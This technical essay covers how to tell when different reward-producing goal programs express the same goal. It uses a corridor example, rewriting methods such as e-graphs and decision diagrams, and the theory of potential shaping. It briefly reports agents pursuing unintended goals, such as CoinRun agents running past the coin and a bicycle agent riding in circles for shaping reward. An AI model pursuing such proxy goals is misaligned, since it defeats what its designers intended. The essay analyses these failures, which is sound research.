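# Goal programs that produce the same behaviour, and how to reduce them to canonical forms

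## Goal programs and four senses of "the same goal"

Goal inference is the attempt to work out from an agent's behaviour what it is trying to achieve. In machine learning, the standard version is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to whatever the agent does, and trains the agent to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Economists do something similar when they infer people's preferences from their choices.

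One way to organise the search for a trained agent's goal is to write goals as programs. A goal program takes a record of what the agent did and returns a reward. The observer works with that record, a goal grammar, and the list of programs that the grammar generates. The grammar is a set of basic terms, such as "at the coin" or "bumped the wall", with rules for combining them. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) used such programs to write down games that people had invented.

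The grammar can be a whole programming language. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model an expert's recorded behaviour and some random play, and has it write candidate reward functions in Python. A candidate scores well if it gives high values to the expert's states and low values to the others. The language model then revises the better candidates using examples of states they got wrong, and the cycle repeats. The search took about 2,000 language model calls per task on four simulated robots that had to learn to move. It returns the single program with the best score.

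An observer can also keep several candidates and weight them. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) weights each program by its prior probability multiplied by the probability it assigns to each recorded action. These programs describe how an agent chooses its actions, not what earns it reward, but the same calculation works for goal programs once the observer makes an assumption about how goals lead to actions.

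With either method, many programs may fit the record about equally well, and the scores do not show whether two high-scoring programs are different hypotheses or the same hypothesis written in two ways. Keeping both copies of one goal wastes effort and can distort the probabilities, but discarding a program that expresses a different goal may mean discarding the right answer.

### Environments, policies and returns

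An environment consists of states, actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run through the environment, and a history is the record of the episode's states and actions.

The return of a history is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount, gamma, once for every step of delay. Gamma is between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 1 on the first move, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. Policies are ranked by their expected return from the start, and a policy is optimal if no other policy ranks higher.

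Real agents make mistakes, so observers often assume a noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, policy. Such an agent may take any action but is more likely to take better ones. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes a now and acts optimally afterwards, and β sets how strongly it favours better actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists optimality and noisy rationality among the three most common assumptions in the field; the third is that the agent maximises return plus a bonus for randomness.

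### Form and meaning

It helps to distinguish a goal program's text, the reward function it computes, and the behaviour that function leads to. Different texts can compute the same function, and different functions can lead to the same behaviour.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make this point with a distinction from linguistics. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in syntax, the way the words are arranged, but share their semantics, the state of affairs they describe. Abel and Ho treat rewards as syntax. Neither a reward of 7 nor a total of 4.3 means anything by itself. On their account, a reward function expresses a preference for some policies, or ways of acting, over others, and that preference is its meaning. Two reward functions that express the same preference therefore mean the same thing, even if their numbers differ.

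A grammar may also have no program for some goals. Abel and Ho cite an earlier theorem, which Abel worked on, showing that some divisions of policies into acceptable and unacceptable cannot come from any reward function that depends only on the most recent state. This is one reason to want a grammar whose programs can read a whole history.

Abel and Ho usually treat a goal's meaning as its full ranking of policies, but when they discuss rewriting a reward function, they treat it as the optimal behaviour alone. Two goals can count as the same under one definition and different under the other, as a small example shows.

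### The corridor

An agent starts in cell 1 of a four-cell corridor and can move left or right. If it moves left in cell 1, it bumps the wall and stays put. A coin lies in cell 4, the episode ends when the agent reaches it, and the discount is 0.9. Here are seven goal programs, with the rewards each gives when the agent walks straight to the coin.

| Program | Rule | Rewards on the three moves | Return |
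|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 for reaching the coin | 0, 0, 1 | 0.81 |
| B | 1 if it is not the case that the agent has not reached the coin | 0, 0, 1 | 0.81 |
| C | 2 for reaching the coin | 0, 0, 2 | 1.62 |
| D | A plus potential shaping | 0.9, 0.8, −1 | 0.81 |
| E | −1 for every step until the episode ends | −1, −1, −1 | −2.71 |
| F | 1 for reaching cell 4 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.81 |
| G | A, with a fine of 5 for bumping the wall | 0, 0, 1 | 0.81 |

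Program D uses potential shaping, which gives each state a number, its potential Phi, and adds gamma × Phi(next state) − Phi(state) to the reward for every move. In D the potentials of the four cells are 0, 1, 2 and 0. The move from cell 1 to cell 2 has a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the move from cell 2 to cell 3 has a reward of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. The last move adds 1 for the coin but subtracts the potential of cell 3, so its reward is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −1.

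Under D, the return for walking straight to the coin is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × (−1) = 0.81, exactly as under A. Someone who read only D would probably conclude that the agent should avoid the coin, since the reward for taking it is −1. The returns also match if the agent steps back once, going 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4. Under A, the agent reaches the coin on the fifth move, for a discounted return of 0.6561. Under D, the five rewards are 0.9, −1, 0.9, 0.8 and −1, and with discounting they also come to 0.6561. D adds a cell's discounted potential when the agent enters it and subtracts the potential when the agent leaves, so the two cancel after discounting. The reward at the coin is negative because it includes the subtraction of potential added on the previous move.

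### Four senses of sameness

How many of these programs the observer should merge depends on the intended use. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) suggests a sensible rule: ambiguity between reward functions is harmless if all the candidates would give the same result in that use. An observer who wants to copy the agent in this corridor can merge many programs, but one who wants to know what the agent would do in another building should merge fewer. The possible classes are nested, each containing the one above it.

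| Test of sameness | Programs that count as the same goal as A |
|---|---|
| Same reward on every history | B |
| Same ranking of policies in every environment, at a fixed discount | B, C, D |
| Same ranking of policies in this corridor | B, C, D, E, F |
| Same optimal behaviour in this corridor | B, C, D, E, F, G |

Two programs have the same goal in this sense if they give the **same reward on every history**, including histories that this corridor cannot produce, such as one with the coin in cell 2. Without those histories, A and F would also count as the same, because they give the same reward on every move as long as the coin lies in cell 4. A and B do count as the same, since a double negation changes nothing. Merging them loses no prediction about what the agent would do anywhere, only the wording, which can affect how easily an agent plans. Abel and Ho compare the goal of eating out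 less with the goal of cooking at home more. The two mean nearly the same, but cooking more is easier to plan from, since a person can start by thinking of a dish.

The gain is also modest, because this test removes only restatements. The observer still has a separate hypothesis for every size of reward.

**Same ranking everywhere.** A grammar that contains numbers can generate infinitely many programs such as "1 for the coin", "2 for the coin" and "3 for the coin", and infinitely many more with different potentials. All of these rank policies as A does in every environment with the same discount, provided that the potential counts as 0 wherever an episode ends (for D, the general result is the shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell from 1999). This test therefore groups infinite families of programs into one class.

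Comparing reward values directly is an unreliable way to find such families. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward function by a large constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward function and its negative, meanwhile, are very close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

Merging C with A is risky, though, if the agent is noisy. Suppose β is 10. From cell 1, moving right leads to a return of 0.81 under A, and bumping the wall first leads to 0.729, so the agent bumps the wall about 31% of the time. C doubles both returns and the gap between them, so the agent bumps the wall only about 17% of the time. Under D the figure is 31% again. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions lead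 to the same noisily rational policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, which changes the rewards of an action's possible outcomes while keeping their expected value. Scaling the rewards is not one of these transformations. In practice, though, the observer rarely knows β, and doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so the observer often can't tell A from C anyway.

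The other risk is that the agent's discount may not be 0.9. That number is written into D's rewards, so with any other discount the advance and the repayment no longer cancel.

Two goals can rank policies the same way in every environment even if no combination of scaling and shaping turns one into the other. Skalse and Abate give an example. Suppose only one action in one state ever earns reward, and it earns 1 if the agent stays where it is and 0.5 if it ends up in the next state. A second goal swaps the two numbers. In any environment, a policy does better under either goal by taking that action more often and sooner, so the rankings agree, but scaling and shaping can't convert one goal into the other. Two goals are related by scaling and shaping exactly when they agree on all gambles between histories, including gambles that no policy could produce in any environment.

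**Same ranking in this corridor.** E ranks histories in this corridor the same way A does, because the return of any history under E is nine times its return under A, minus 10. For the straight path, 9 × 0.81 − 10 = −2.71. This holds even though E doesn't refer to the coin and every reward it gives is negative. The coin is at the end, so getting to the end quickly means getting to the coin quickly. F agrees with A simply because the coin is in cell 4.

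E and F differ from A in how they treat events that never happen here. If a trapdoor to the left of cell 1 ended the episode, the agent should jump in under E, since the penalty would be 1 instead of 2.71. Under A it should still walk to the coin. A slippery floor would not separate E from A as long as reaching the coin remained the only way to finish. Changing the starting cell would not separate them either, because Skalse and Abate show that if two reward functions rank policies the same way from one starting state, they do so from every starting state, assuming the agent can reach every state.

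Merging at this level makes sense for an observer who only cares about this corridor, but it is dangerous for one who wants to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, as a well-known case of trained agents shows. CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and enemies, and looks for a coin. *CoinRun* (2023) describes two reward functions for the game, one that gives 1 when the agent first gets the coin and one that gives 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, these are A and F on a larger scale. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin. The agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, a result that *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates. An observer who had merged the two goals during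 training and kept "get the coin" as the representative would have wrongly predicted that the agents would go for the coin.

**Same optimal behaviour in this corridor.** An optimal agent goes right three times and never touches the wall, so it never incurs G's penalty of 5, and G now belongs to the class. This is the loosest test and it removes the most programs.

Two goals with the same optimal policies can still rank imperfect policies differently. Suppose a clumsy agent goes left or right with equal probability in cell 1 and goes right everywhere else, while an aimless agent walks back and forth between cells 1 and 2 for ever. Under A, the clumsy agent does better, with an expected return of about 0.74 against 0 for the aimless one. Under G, fines reduce the clumsy agent's expected return to about −3.81, and the aimless agent does better. The difference between A and G therefore matters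 if the agent is noisy or if something blocks the way to the coin. Skalse and Abate prove that every environment has such pairs of goals, with the same optimal policies but different rankings, unless it has just one state and two actions.

Even this loosest test is stricter than fitting the record. Under a program that always gives a reward of 0, every policy is optimal, including walking straight to the coin, so the program fits a record of perfect play as well as A does. But it fails the test, because standing at the wall for ever is optimal under it and not under A. To rule this program out, the observer has to assume that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. An agent with this program would then sometimes go left, so an agent that never does must have some reason to go right. Skalse and Abate show that, without this assumption, watching an optimal agent does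 not in general determine even which policies are optimal for its goal.

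## Rewriting goal programs into normal forms

Programs that give the same reward on every history are safe to merge, but finding them all is hard because even a small grammar can express a goal in very many ways.

Suppose the goal is to reach the coin, hold the key, stay dry and never bump the wall. These four conditions can be written in 24 orders. "And" joins two things at a time, so each order also needs brackets, which can be placed in five ways. If the conditions are p, q, r and s, in that order, the five ways are ((pq)r)s, (p(qr))s, (pq)(rs), p((qr)s) and p(q(rs)). The same goal therefore has 24 × 5 = 120 texts, and a prior that treats every text as a separate hypothesis counts it 120 times. A fifth condition raises the number to 1,680 and a sixth to 30,240.

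### Where the duplicates come from

| Source | Example | Rule that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Double negation | not not coin | Replace "not not p" with "p" |
| Order | key and coin, coin and key | Sort the conditions |
| Bracketing | (coin and key) and dry | Move all brackets to the right |
| Repetition | coin and coin | Replace "p and p" with "p" |
| Implied clauses | coin and (coin or key) | Replace "p and (p or q)" with "p" |
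| Constants | a reward of 2 + 3 for the coin | Do the arithmetic |
| Time | eventually eventually coin | Replace "eventually eventually p" with "eventually p" |

Here "eventually p" means that p is true now or at some later step, and "always p" means that p is true now and at every later step.

"Eventually (coin or key)" is the same as "eventually coin or eventually key", but the matching rule for "and" is false. An agent that picks up the key, drops it and then takes the coin satisfies "eventually coin and eventually key" but not "eventually (coin and key)", which requires it to have both at once. Other identities depend on whether episodes end. On a finite history, "always eventually p" and "eventually always p" both mean that p is true at the last step. On an infinite history where p keeps switching between true and false, "always eventually p" is true and "eventually always p" is false.

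Programming languages add exceptions of their own. GRACE's candidates are Python programs, and Python skips the right-hand side of an "and" if the left-hand side is false. A program can therefore check that a door exists before checking whether it is open. If the two checks are swapped, the program crashes in any room without a door. Moving the brackets in a sum can also change the result slightly. Python computes (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 as 0.6000000000000001 but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6.

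Whether one clause implies another can also depend on what the conditions mean. "At most 5 steps and at most 10 steps" reduces to "at most 5 steps", but this reduction requires a rule about numbers.

### Term rewriting

Term rewriting uses each identity in one direction, as an instruction to replace one pattern with another. A program is in normal form if no rule applies to it. Take the formula `not not coin and (not bump and coin)`, where `coin` means that the agent reached the coin and `bump` means that it bumped the wall. Four rules are enough to simplify it:

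1. Replace `not not x` with `x`.
2. Replace `x and x` with `x`.
3. Replace `(x and y) and z` with `x and (y and z)`.
4. Swap neighbouring conditions that are out of order, where the order is `bump`, `not bump`, `coin`, `not coin`.

Rule 1 gives `coin and (not bump and coin)`. Rule 4 moves `not bump` to the front, which gives `not bump and (coin and coin)`. Rule 2 reduces that to `not bump and coin`, and no further rule applies.

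Such a system is reliable if it has two properties, termination and confluence. Termination means that every chain of replacements stops. Without a fixed order, rule 4 would swap the same two conditions back and forth forever. Confluence means that chains starting from the same program can always be continued to the same result, whichever rule is applied first.

The four rules above terminate, but they aren't confluent. For example, `(not bump and not bump) and coin` becomes `not bump and coin` if rule 2 is applied first. If rule 3 is applied first, it becomes `not bump and (not bump and coin)`. Rewriting then stops, because the conditions are already in order and rule 2 doesn't match copies that belong to different "and"s. Adding a fifth rule, which replaces `x and (x and y)` with `x and y`, makes both orders end in `not bump and coin`.

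Donald Knuth devised a general test for such gaps, which the survey *Rewrite Systems* describes. For a terminating system, it is enough to check that wherever two rules overlap, both results lead to the same normal form. Knuth–Bendix completion turns each failure into a new rule and repeats the test. Schifferer, Ullrich and Hack (2026), in *Augmenting Rewrite Rule Sets via Knuth-Bendix Completion*, note that a standard run can succeed, run forever, or fail on an equation such as x + y = y + x, which has no simpler side. Rules with a fixed order, like rule 4, avoid this kind of failure.

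If the system terminates and is confluent, every program has exactly one normal form. Two programs are then equal under the chosen equations if and only if their normal forms match letter for letter.

A search can use the rules without rewriting any programs. It drops every candidate to which a rule applies, because it will generate the normal form separately as long as the grammar allows it. It also never needs to build larger programs from a dropped candidate, since those would be reducible too. In an example from Stanford University course slides, this reduces a set of ten arithmetic expressions, including x + 0, y + x and 1 + 1, to seven.

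*Modelling Program Spaces in Program Synthesis with Constraints* (Hinnerichs, Swinkels and colleagues, 2025) describes BART, a solver that forbids redundant program shapes before the search builds them. Users can ban "1 × anything", fix the order of the two sides of a sum, or ban an if-then-else whose branches are identical. On six enumeration tasks, such constraints removed up to 99% of programs and made enumeration 100 to 1,000 times faster. BART can also enforce preferences, such as at most one if-then-else per program. An observer of goals should keep preferences separate from the constraints that remove redundancy, because preferences remove programs that differ in meaning from those that remain.

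Savings on this scale are not guaranteed. *Close is Good Enough* (2025) reports that precise equivalences only marginally reduced its search space of programs assembled from library functions. The savings from a normal form depend on how many of the grammar's programs restate other programs.

### Truth tables and decision diagrams

The formula `coin or (not coin and key)` means the same as `coin or key`, but a rule set that only shortens formulas can easily fail to reduce the first to the second. One way to do it is to first rewrite the formula as a longer one, `(coin or not coin) and (coin or key)`. The left-hand bracket is always true, so it can be removed.

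A truth table avoids the problem by listing the formula's value for every combination of conditions. The goal `not bump and coin` is true in only one of four cases, when the agent reached the coin and did not bump the wall. The longer formula `not not coin and (not bump and coin)` is also true only in that case. If the cases are always listed in the same order, the column of values is a canonical form, because two formulas have the same column exactly when they are logically equivalent. However, each new condition doubles the number of rows, so a table for 20 conditions has more than a million.

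A binary decision diagram represents a formula as a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. For this goal, the first question is "did the agent reach the coin?" If not, the formula is false. If so, the next question is "did it bump the wall?", and the formula is true only if it did not. To make the diagram canonical, the program that builds it puts the questions in a fixed order, removes any question whose two answers lead to the same place, and stores identical parts only once. Randal Bryant proved in 1986 that equivalent formulas then have identical diagrams.

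The order of the questions can greatly affect the diagram's size. Suppose there are ten keys and ten doors, and the goal is to take any key and open its matching door. If the questions are ordered key 1, door 1, key 2, door 2 and so on, the diagram has 22 nodes, counting the two final answers. If all the key questions come before the door questions, the diagram has 2,048 nodes, because it has to record which keys the agent took.

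A search can generate normal forms directly, rather than generating program texts and then comparing their meanings. Shepherd, Kammar and Polgreen (2026), in *NSynC*, do this for a small programming language with functions, pairs and if-then-else choices. Their normal forms resemble decision diagrams, in that they test conditions in a fixed order and omit any test whose branches are identical. Shepherd et al. prove that no two candidates the search produces have the same meaning. On 166 randomly generated problems, the search had a geometric mean speedup of 8.93 over their version of an earlier method, MYTH.

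But MYTH also solved 37 problems that NSynC did not. Fixing the order of the tests sometimes creates extra branches, and the examples given to the search don't cover all of them. A canonical text is unique, but it isn't always the shortest or the easiest to find.

Truth tables and decision diagrams also treat their conditions as independent. They represent "at most 5 steps" and "at most 5 steps and at most 10 steps" differently unless the observer excludes the impossible case in which the agent takes at most 5 steps but more than 10.

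### E-graphs

Ordinary rewriting discards the old text each time it applies a rule, which can lose a simplification. *Pudding* (2026), a compiler for computing inside memory chips, illustrates this with a majority function, which is true if at least two of its three inputs are true. An equivalent goal is "at least two of: coin, key, and (at least two of: coin, dry, dry)". The inner part is simply "dry", so the whole reduces to "at least two of: coin, key, dry". Applying a valid regrouping rule first instead gives "at least two of: coin, dry, and (at least two of: coin, key, dry)". No condition now appears twice in the same list, so the obvious simplification is no longer available.

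An e-graph, short for equality graph, keeps both versions. *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte* (2026) traces the structure to work by Kozen in 1977 and Nelson in 1980. It consists of e-classes, which are groups of expressions known to be equal. Each entry in a class, called an e-node, is an operation applied to other classes. For `not not coin and (not bump and coin)`, the graph starts with seven classes:

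| Class | Contents |
|---|---|
| K1 | coin |
| K2 | not K1 |
| K3 | not K2 |
| K4 | bump |
| K5 | not K4 |
| K6 | K5 and K1 |
| K7 | K3 and K6 |

K3 equals K1 by the double negation rule, so the two merge, and K7 now contains `K1 and K6`. Swapping the conditions in K6 adds `K1 and K5` to it. K7 therefore includes `K1 and (K1 and K5)`, which regroups to `(K1 and K1) and K5`. The repetition rule reduces `K1 and K1` to K1, so K7 also contains `K1 and K5`. K6 already contains it, so K6 and K7 merge.

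This last merge relies on congruence, which means that if two parts are equal, putting either into the same larger program gives equal results. The merged class contains an entry that refers to the class itself, so it represents infinitely many texts, including `coin and (coin and (coin and not bump))`.

Equality saturation adds equal expressions in this way until the rules produce nothing new or time runs out. A separate step, extraction, picks the expression in a class with the lowest score on some measure, as *SkyEgg* (2025) does when it compares hardware designs. If the measure is length, `not bump and coin` ties with `coin and not bump`, and a fixed order breaks the tie.

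The graph stays compact because expressions share their common parts. *EGG-SR* (2025) gives the example of log(x₁³x₂²) and log(x₁³) + log(x₂²), for which the graph stores x₁³ and x₂² once each. With many such choices, one graph can hold exponentially many expressions. In 2021, Willsey and colleagues published egg, a software library that made e-graphs faster and easier to adapt to new kinds of program.

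Symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data, provides some evidence of how much repeated work an e-graph can avoid. De Franca and Kronberger (2025), in *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression*, cite an earlier finding that up to 60% of the expressions visited by genetic programming, a search that mutates and combines formulas, are equivalent to ones it has already visited. Their program, SymRegg, looks up each new formula in an e-graph and evaluates it only if neither it nor a known equivalent has come up before. It also folds constants, replacing two adjustable numbers with one where one is enough, so θ₁x/θ₂ becomes θ₁x.

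SymRegg was run 30 times on each of four datasets, with two limits on formula length and up to 50,000 evaluations per run. Tiny-GP, a simple genetic programming system without e-graphs, often needed ten times as many evaluations to do equally well. The two programs also choose candidates differently, so the e-graph may not explain the whole gap. Fewer evaluations did not always mean less time. Operon, a highly optimised alternative, finished in about 1 to 3 seconds, while SymRegg took 53 to 120. Reducing evaluations may save more time in goal inference, because scoring a goal often means working out how an agent with that goal would behave, which can take far more computation than evaluating a short formula.

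Duplicates are also useful because equivalent texts give a search more ways to reach a new goal. For example, changing one symbol in `coin and coin` produces different programs from changing one symbol in `coin`. With an e-graph, a search can mutate any of the equivalent texts but needs to evaluate only one of them.

Schifferer and colleagues compared one-path rewriters with e-graphs on random arithmetic expressions with ten binary operators and no division or powers. Their best one-path rewriter removed an average of 10.88 symbols in about 0.00009 seconds, while their best e-graph version removed 14.13 in one second. An observer with millions of candidates would probably do best to use one-path rewriting on all of them and the e-graph only on those that fit the behaviour well.

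### Facts about one environment

The rule "replace `not not p` with `p`" follows from the meaning of "not" and holds for every history. The rule "replace `reached cell 4` with `reached the coin`" works only while the coin lies in cell 4. With the second rule, the observer would merge programs A and F from the corridor, giving a weaker equivalence that holds only in this environment.

An e-graph accepts either kind of rule, and congruence then merges larger programs that differ only in the merged terms. Once `reached cell 4` and `reached the coin` share a class, so do "reach cell 4 without bumping the wall" and "reach the coin without bumping the wall", along with every other pair that differs only in this respect. None of the basic operations (add, look up and merge) splits a class again when the coin moves and the two goals are no longer equivalent.

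Program synthesis often deliberately uses local facts. *ImageEye* (2023), which writes programs to edit batches of images, simplifies partial programs using facts about the images its user supplied. If one part of a program finds only objects that another part also finds in those images, the redundant part can be dropped, even if other images would make it necessary. This is reasonable when the aim is to match the examples, but riskier when the aim is to learn what an agent wants, as with the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin.

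A sensible arrangement is to apply the language's identities first and store the result. The observer can then merge more programs in a separate copy labelled with the environment, and discard that copy when the environment changes.

### What normal forms miss

If goal programs are unrestricted, no method can decide for every pair whether the two are equivalent. Let M be any computer program that takes no input, and consider a goal program that gives 1 for reaching the coin but subtracts 1 if M would finish within as many steps as the history has moves. An observer can always compute this reward. The program agrees with "1 for reaching the coin" on every history exactly when M never finishes, so a method for deciding equivalence would also decide whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for every M.

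Johnson, Reynolds and colleagues (2024) face the same obstacle in *The SemGuS Toolkit* when checking programs written in user-defined languages. Their verifier is sound but incomplete, so any verdict it reaches is correct, but it cannot always reach one.

Equivalence is easier to decide for goals written in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", but it is still hard. Sistla and Clarke proved in 1985 that deciding whether a formula of linear temporal logic can be true is PSPACE-complete. Such problems need only a polynomial amount of memory, but every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the formula. Equivalence is just as hard, since two formulas are equivalent exactly if no history makes one true and the other false. The complexity is the same for histories that end. For goals over such histories, a minimal automaton would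 be a canonical form, though it can be vastly larger than the formula.

Even with simple rules, an e-graph may never saturate. *rEGGression* (2025) notes that saturation is often impossible because some rules make the graph grow without end. SymRegg runs only one round of rules for each new formula, so it misses some equivalent formulas.

An observer can tolerate missed duplicates. They waste time, but the goal is still on the list and a later check can merge the copies. A false merge is harder to undo because, if the search keeps the wrong representative, more data about the agent can be evidence against it but can't restore the program it replaced.

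One bad rule can merge goals across a whole grammar. Schifferer and colleagues point out that the rules 0/x = 0 and x/x = 1 look harmless, but together they prove that 1 = 0 when x = 0. Any number equals 1 times that number, and 0 times that number is 0, so an e-graph with ordinary arithmetic rules could then merge every reward with 0. The goal of reaching the coin would be in the same class as the goal of doing nothing in particular. Applying the two rules only when x is not 0 prevents this.

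To guard against errors of this kind, *Verifying and Improving Halide's Term Rewriting System with Program Synthesis* set out to prove that the handwritten rules in Halide, a compiler widely used in industry, are correct. Rules learned by testing need the same scrutiny, because agreement on a sample of inputs doesn't prove that the two sides of a rule are always equal. If no proof is feasible, the observer can run both sides on random histories, including ones the corridor could never produce, and reject the rule if the rewards ever differ.

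## Changes to a reward function that leave behaviour unchanged

Program A gives a reward of 1 for reaching the coin, and program D adds potential shaping to A. The two give different rewards on the first move, so no rewriting rule that holds on every history can merge them. But an agent with a discount of 0.9 behaves the same way under both, so an observer can't tell from its behaviour which program it has. To merge such pairs, the observer needs to know which changes to a reward function leave behaviour unchanged.

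### Potential shaping

This question first came up in the design of reward functions. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal learns slowly, so designers may add small rewards for progress. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls that Randløv and Alstrøm tried this in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

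The same problem arises in the corridor if a designer adds a reward of 0.5 to program A for every move to the right. Walking straight to the coin then returns 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1.5, or about 2.17. Walking to cell 3 and then stepping back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever returns about 2.87, so the best plan is never to take the coin.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that cannot do this, the potential shaping already used in program D. With Φ for the potential, the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a becomes

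R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that R and R′ have the same optimal policies, whatever the potentials are and wherever the actions lead. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) credit Porteus with a similar result from 1975.

The proof is a cancellation. Take a history that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The shaping terms add this to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

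The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that, and so on, so the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the history never ends and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) tends to 0, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This is the same for every history that starts in s₀. A policy's expected return is an average over these histories, so every policy's expected return shifts by −Φ(s₀) and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

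The agent should take the coin under program D even though D's reward for doing so is −1. Cell 3 has a potential of 2, so every return from cell 3 is 2 lower under D than under A. Taking the coin returns −1 instead of 1, and avoiding it for ever returns −2 instead of 0.

Q(s, a) also falls by Φ(s) for every action a, so the differences in value between actions do not change. A noisily rational agent's choices depend only on these differences, so it bumps the wall 31% of the time under both A and D. Nearly optimal policies also stay exactly as close to optimal as before.

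Shaping can still change how quickly an agent learns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that has no shaping rewards but starts with the potentials added to its estimates of Q. For many ways of choosing actions, the two learners also behave identically. Even an observer who watched all of training might therefore be unable to distinguish D from A with the potentials added to its initial estimates.

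### Where an episode ends

If an episode stops after n moves, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not shrink to zero. It depends on where and when the agent stopped, and therefore on the agent's actions, so it can change which policy is best.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. Entering the first earns nothing and entering the second earns 100, so the agent should choose the second. If the first has a potential of 1,000, the second 10, and the state before them 0, the reward for entering the first becomes 1000γ and the reward for entering the second becomes 100 + 10γ. When the discount factor γ is above 10/99, the agent should now choose the first.

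A nonzero potential at even one final state can change the optimal behaviour. If the coin's cell had a potential of −2 in program D, the last move would give 1 + 0.9 × (−2) − 2 = −2.8, and the straight walk would return −0.648. Pacing between cells 1 and 2 for ever would return 0, so the agent should avoid the coin.

Setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends fixes this problem. Grześ notes that making the last shaping reward 0 is not enough, because the potential of the second-to-last state is then never subtracted. He also treats a state as final for that run if a time limit ends the episode there. Incomplete recordings require the same care. On a recording that stops when the agent reaches cell 3, A returns 0 and D returns 1.62, so an observer who compared those totals would wrongly conclude that the two goals differ.

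### Why only potential shaping is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added term is not potential shaping, it changes the optimal policies for some environment and some original reward function, though not necessarily for all of them. G's fine doesn't change optimal behaviour in this corridor, but if bumping the wall opened the only door to the coin, the fine would outweigh the coin and change the optimal policy.

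The original proof relies on a very wide range of environments, in which any action can lead from any state to any other, even by teleporting the agent. An observer can usually rule some of these environments out. In a grid of rooms, for example, the observer may not know where the walls are but does know that the agent can't jump across the building. Perhaps some other kind of bonus would leave behaviour unchanged in all the environments that remain.

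*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) replaces the old condition with a much weaker one. Wherever a state can lead to two different next states, there must be one action that can lead to the first and a different action that can lead to the second. If that holds, potential shaping is still the only term one can add to every reward function without changing the optimal policies.

The ordinary corridor meets this condition, since left and right lead to different cells. In a deterministic environment like this one, the converse has a short proof. Suppose F is safe to add to any reward function, and add it to −F. The sum is 0 everywhere, so every policy is optimal under it. Since F is safe to add, every policy must also have been optimal under −F. The return under −F from a state s is therefore the same whatever the agent does. Call it Φ(s). Splitting off the reward for the first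 move gives Φ(s) = −F(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′), which rearranges to F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). So F is potential shaping. At the coin there are no more rewards to collect, so Φ is 0 there, as required.

The converse applies only to a fixed term that preserves the optimal policies when added to any goal. Doubling a reward function also preserves its optimal policies and isn't potential shaping, but it isn't a counterexample, because the term it adds isn't safe with every goal. Doubling A adds "1 for the coin", and adding the same term to a program that fines the agent for touching the coin could turn the fine into a net reward and reverse the optimal behaviour. More changes are harmless when an observer compares only two particular goals, as is often the case.

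Jenner and colleagues also give a quick check for whether two programs differ by shaping. It takes two different two-move paths between the same start and end states and adds up the difference between the programs along each. Shaping gives the same total on both paths, because the total depends only on the start and end states. G and A fail this check. Bumping the wall twice and stepping right and back both start and end in cell 1, but the first gives 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 less reward under G than under A, while the second gives the same reward under both. Passing the check proves that the difference is shaping only if any two moves out of a state can lead to the same state on the next move. The corridor lacks this property at the coin, where the episode ends.

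### Scaling, and rewards for slipping

Positive scaling, which turns A into C, also preserves the ranking of policies, because it multiplies every return by the same number. The other harmless change redistributes reward among an action's possible outcomes while keeping the expected reward the same. Suppose the floor in cell 3 is slippery, so that moving right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. One program gives 1 for reaching the coin, and another gives 4 for slipping and nothing for the coin. The expected reward for each attempt is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 under the first and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 under the second. Both programs therefore give every policy the same expected return, which is about 0.79 for the straight walk, repeated until it succeeds.

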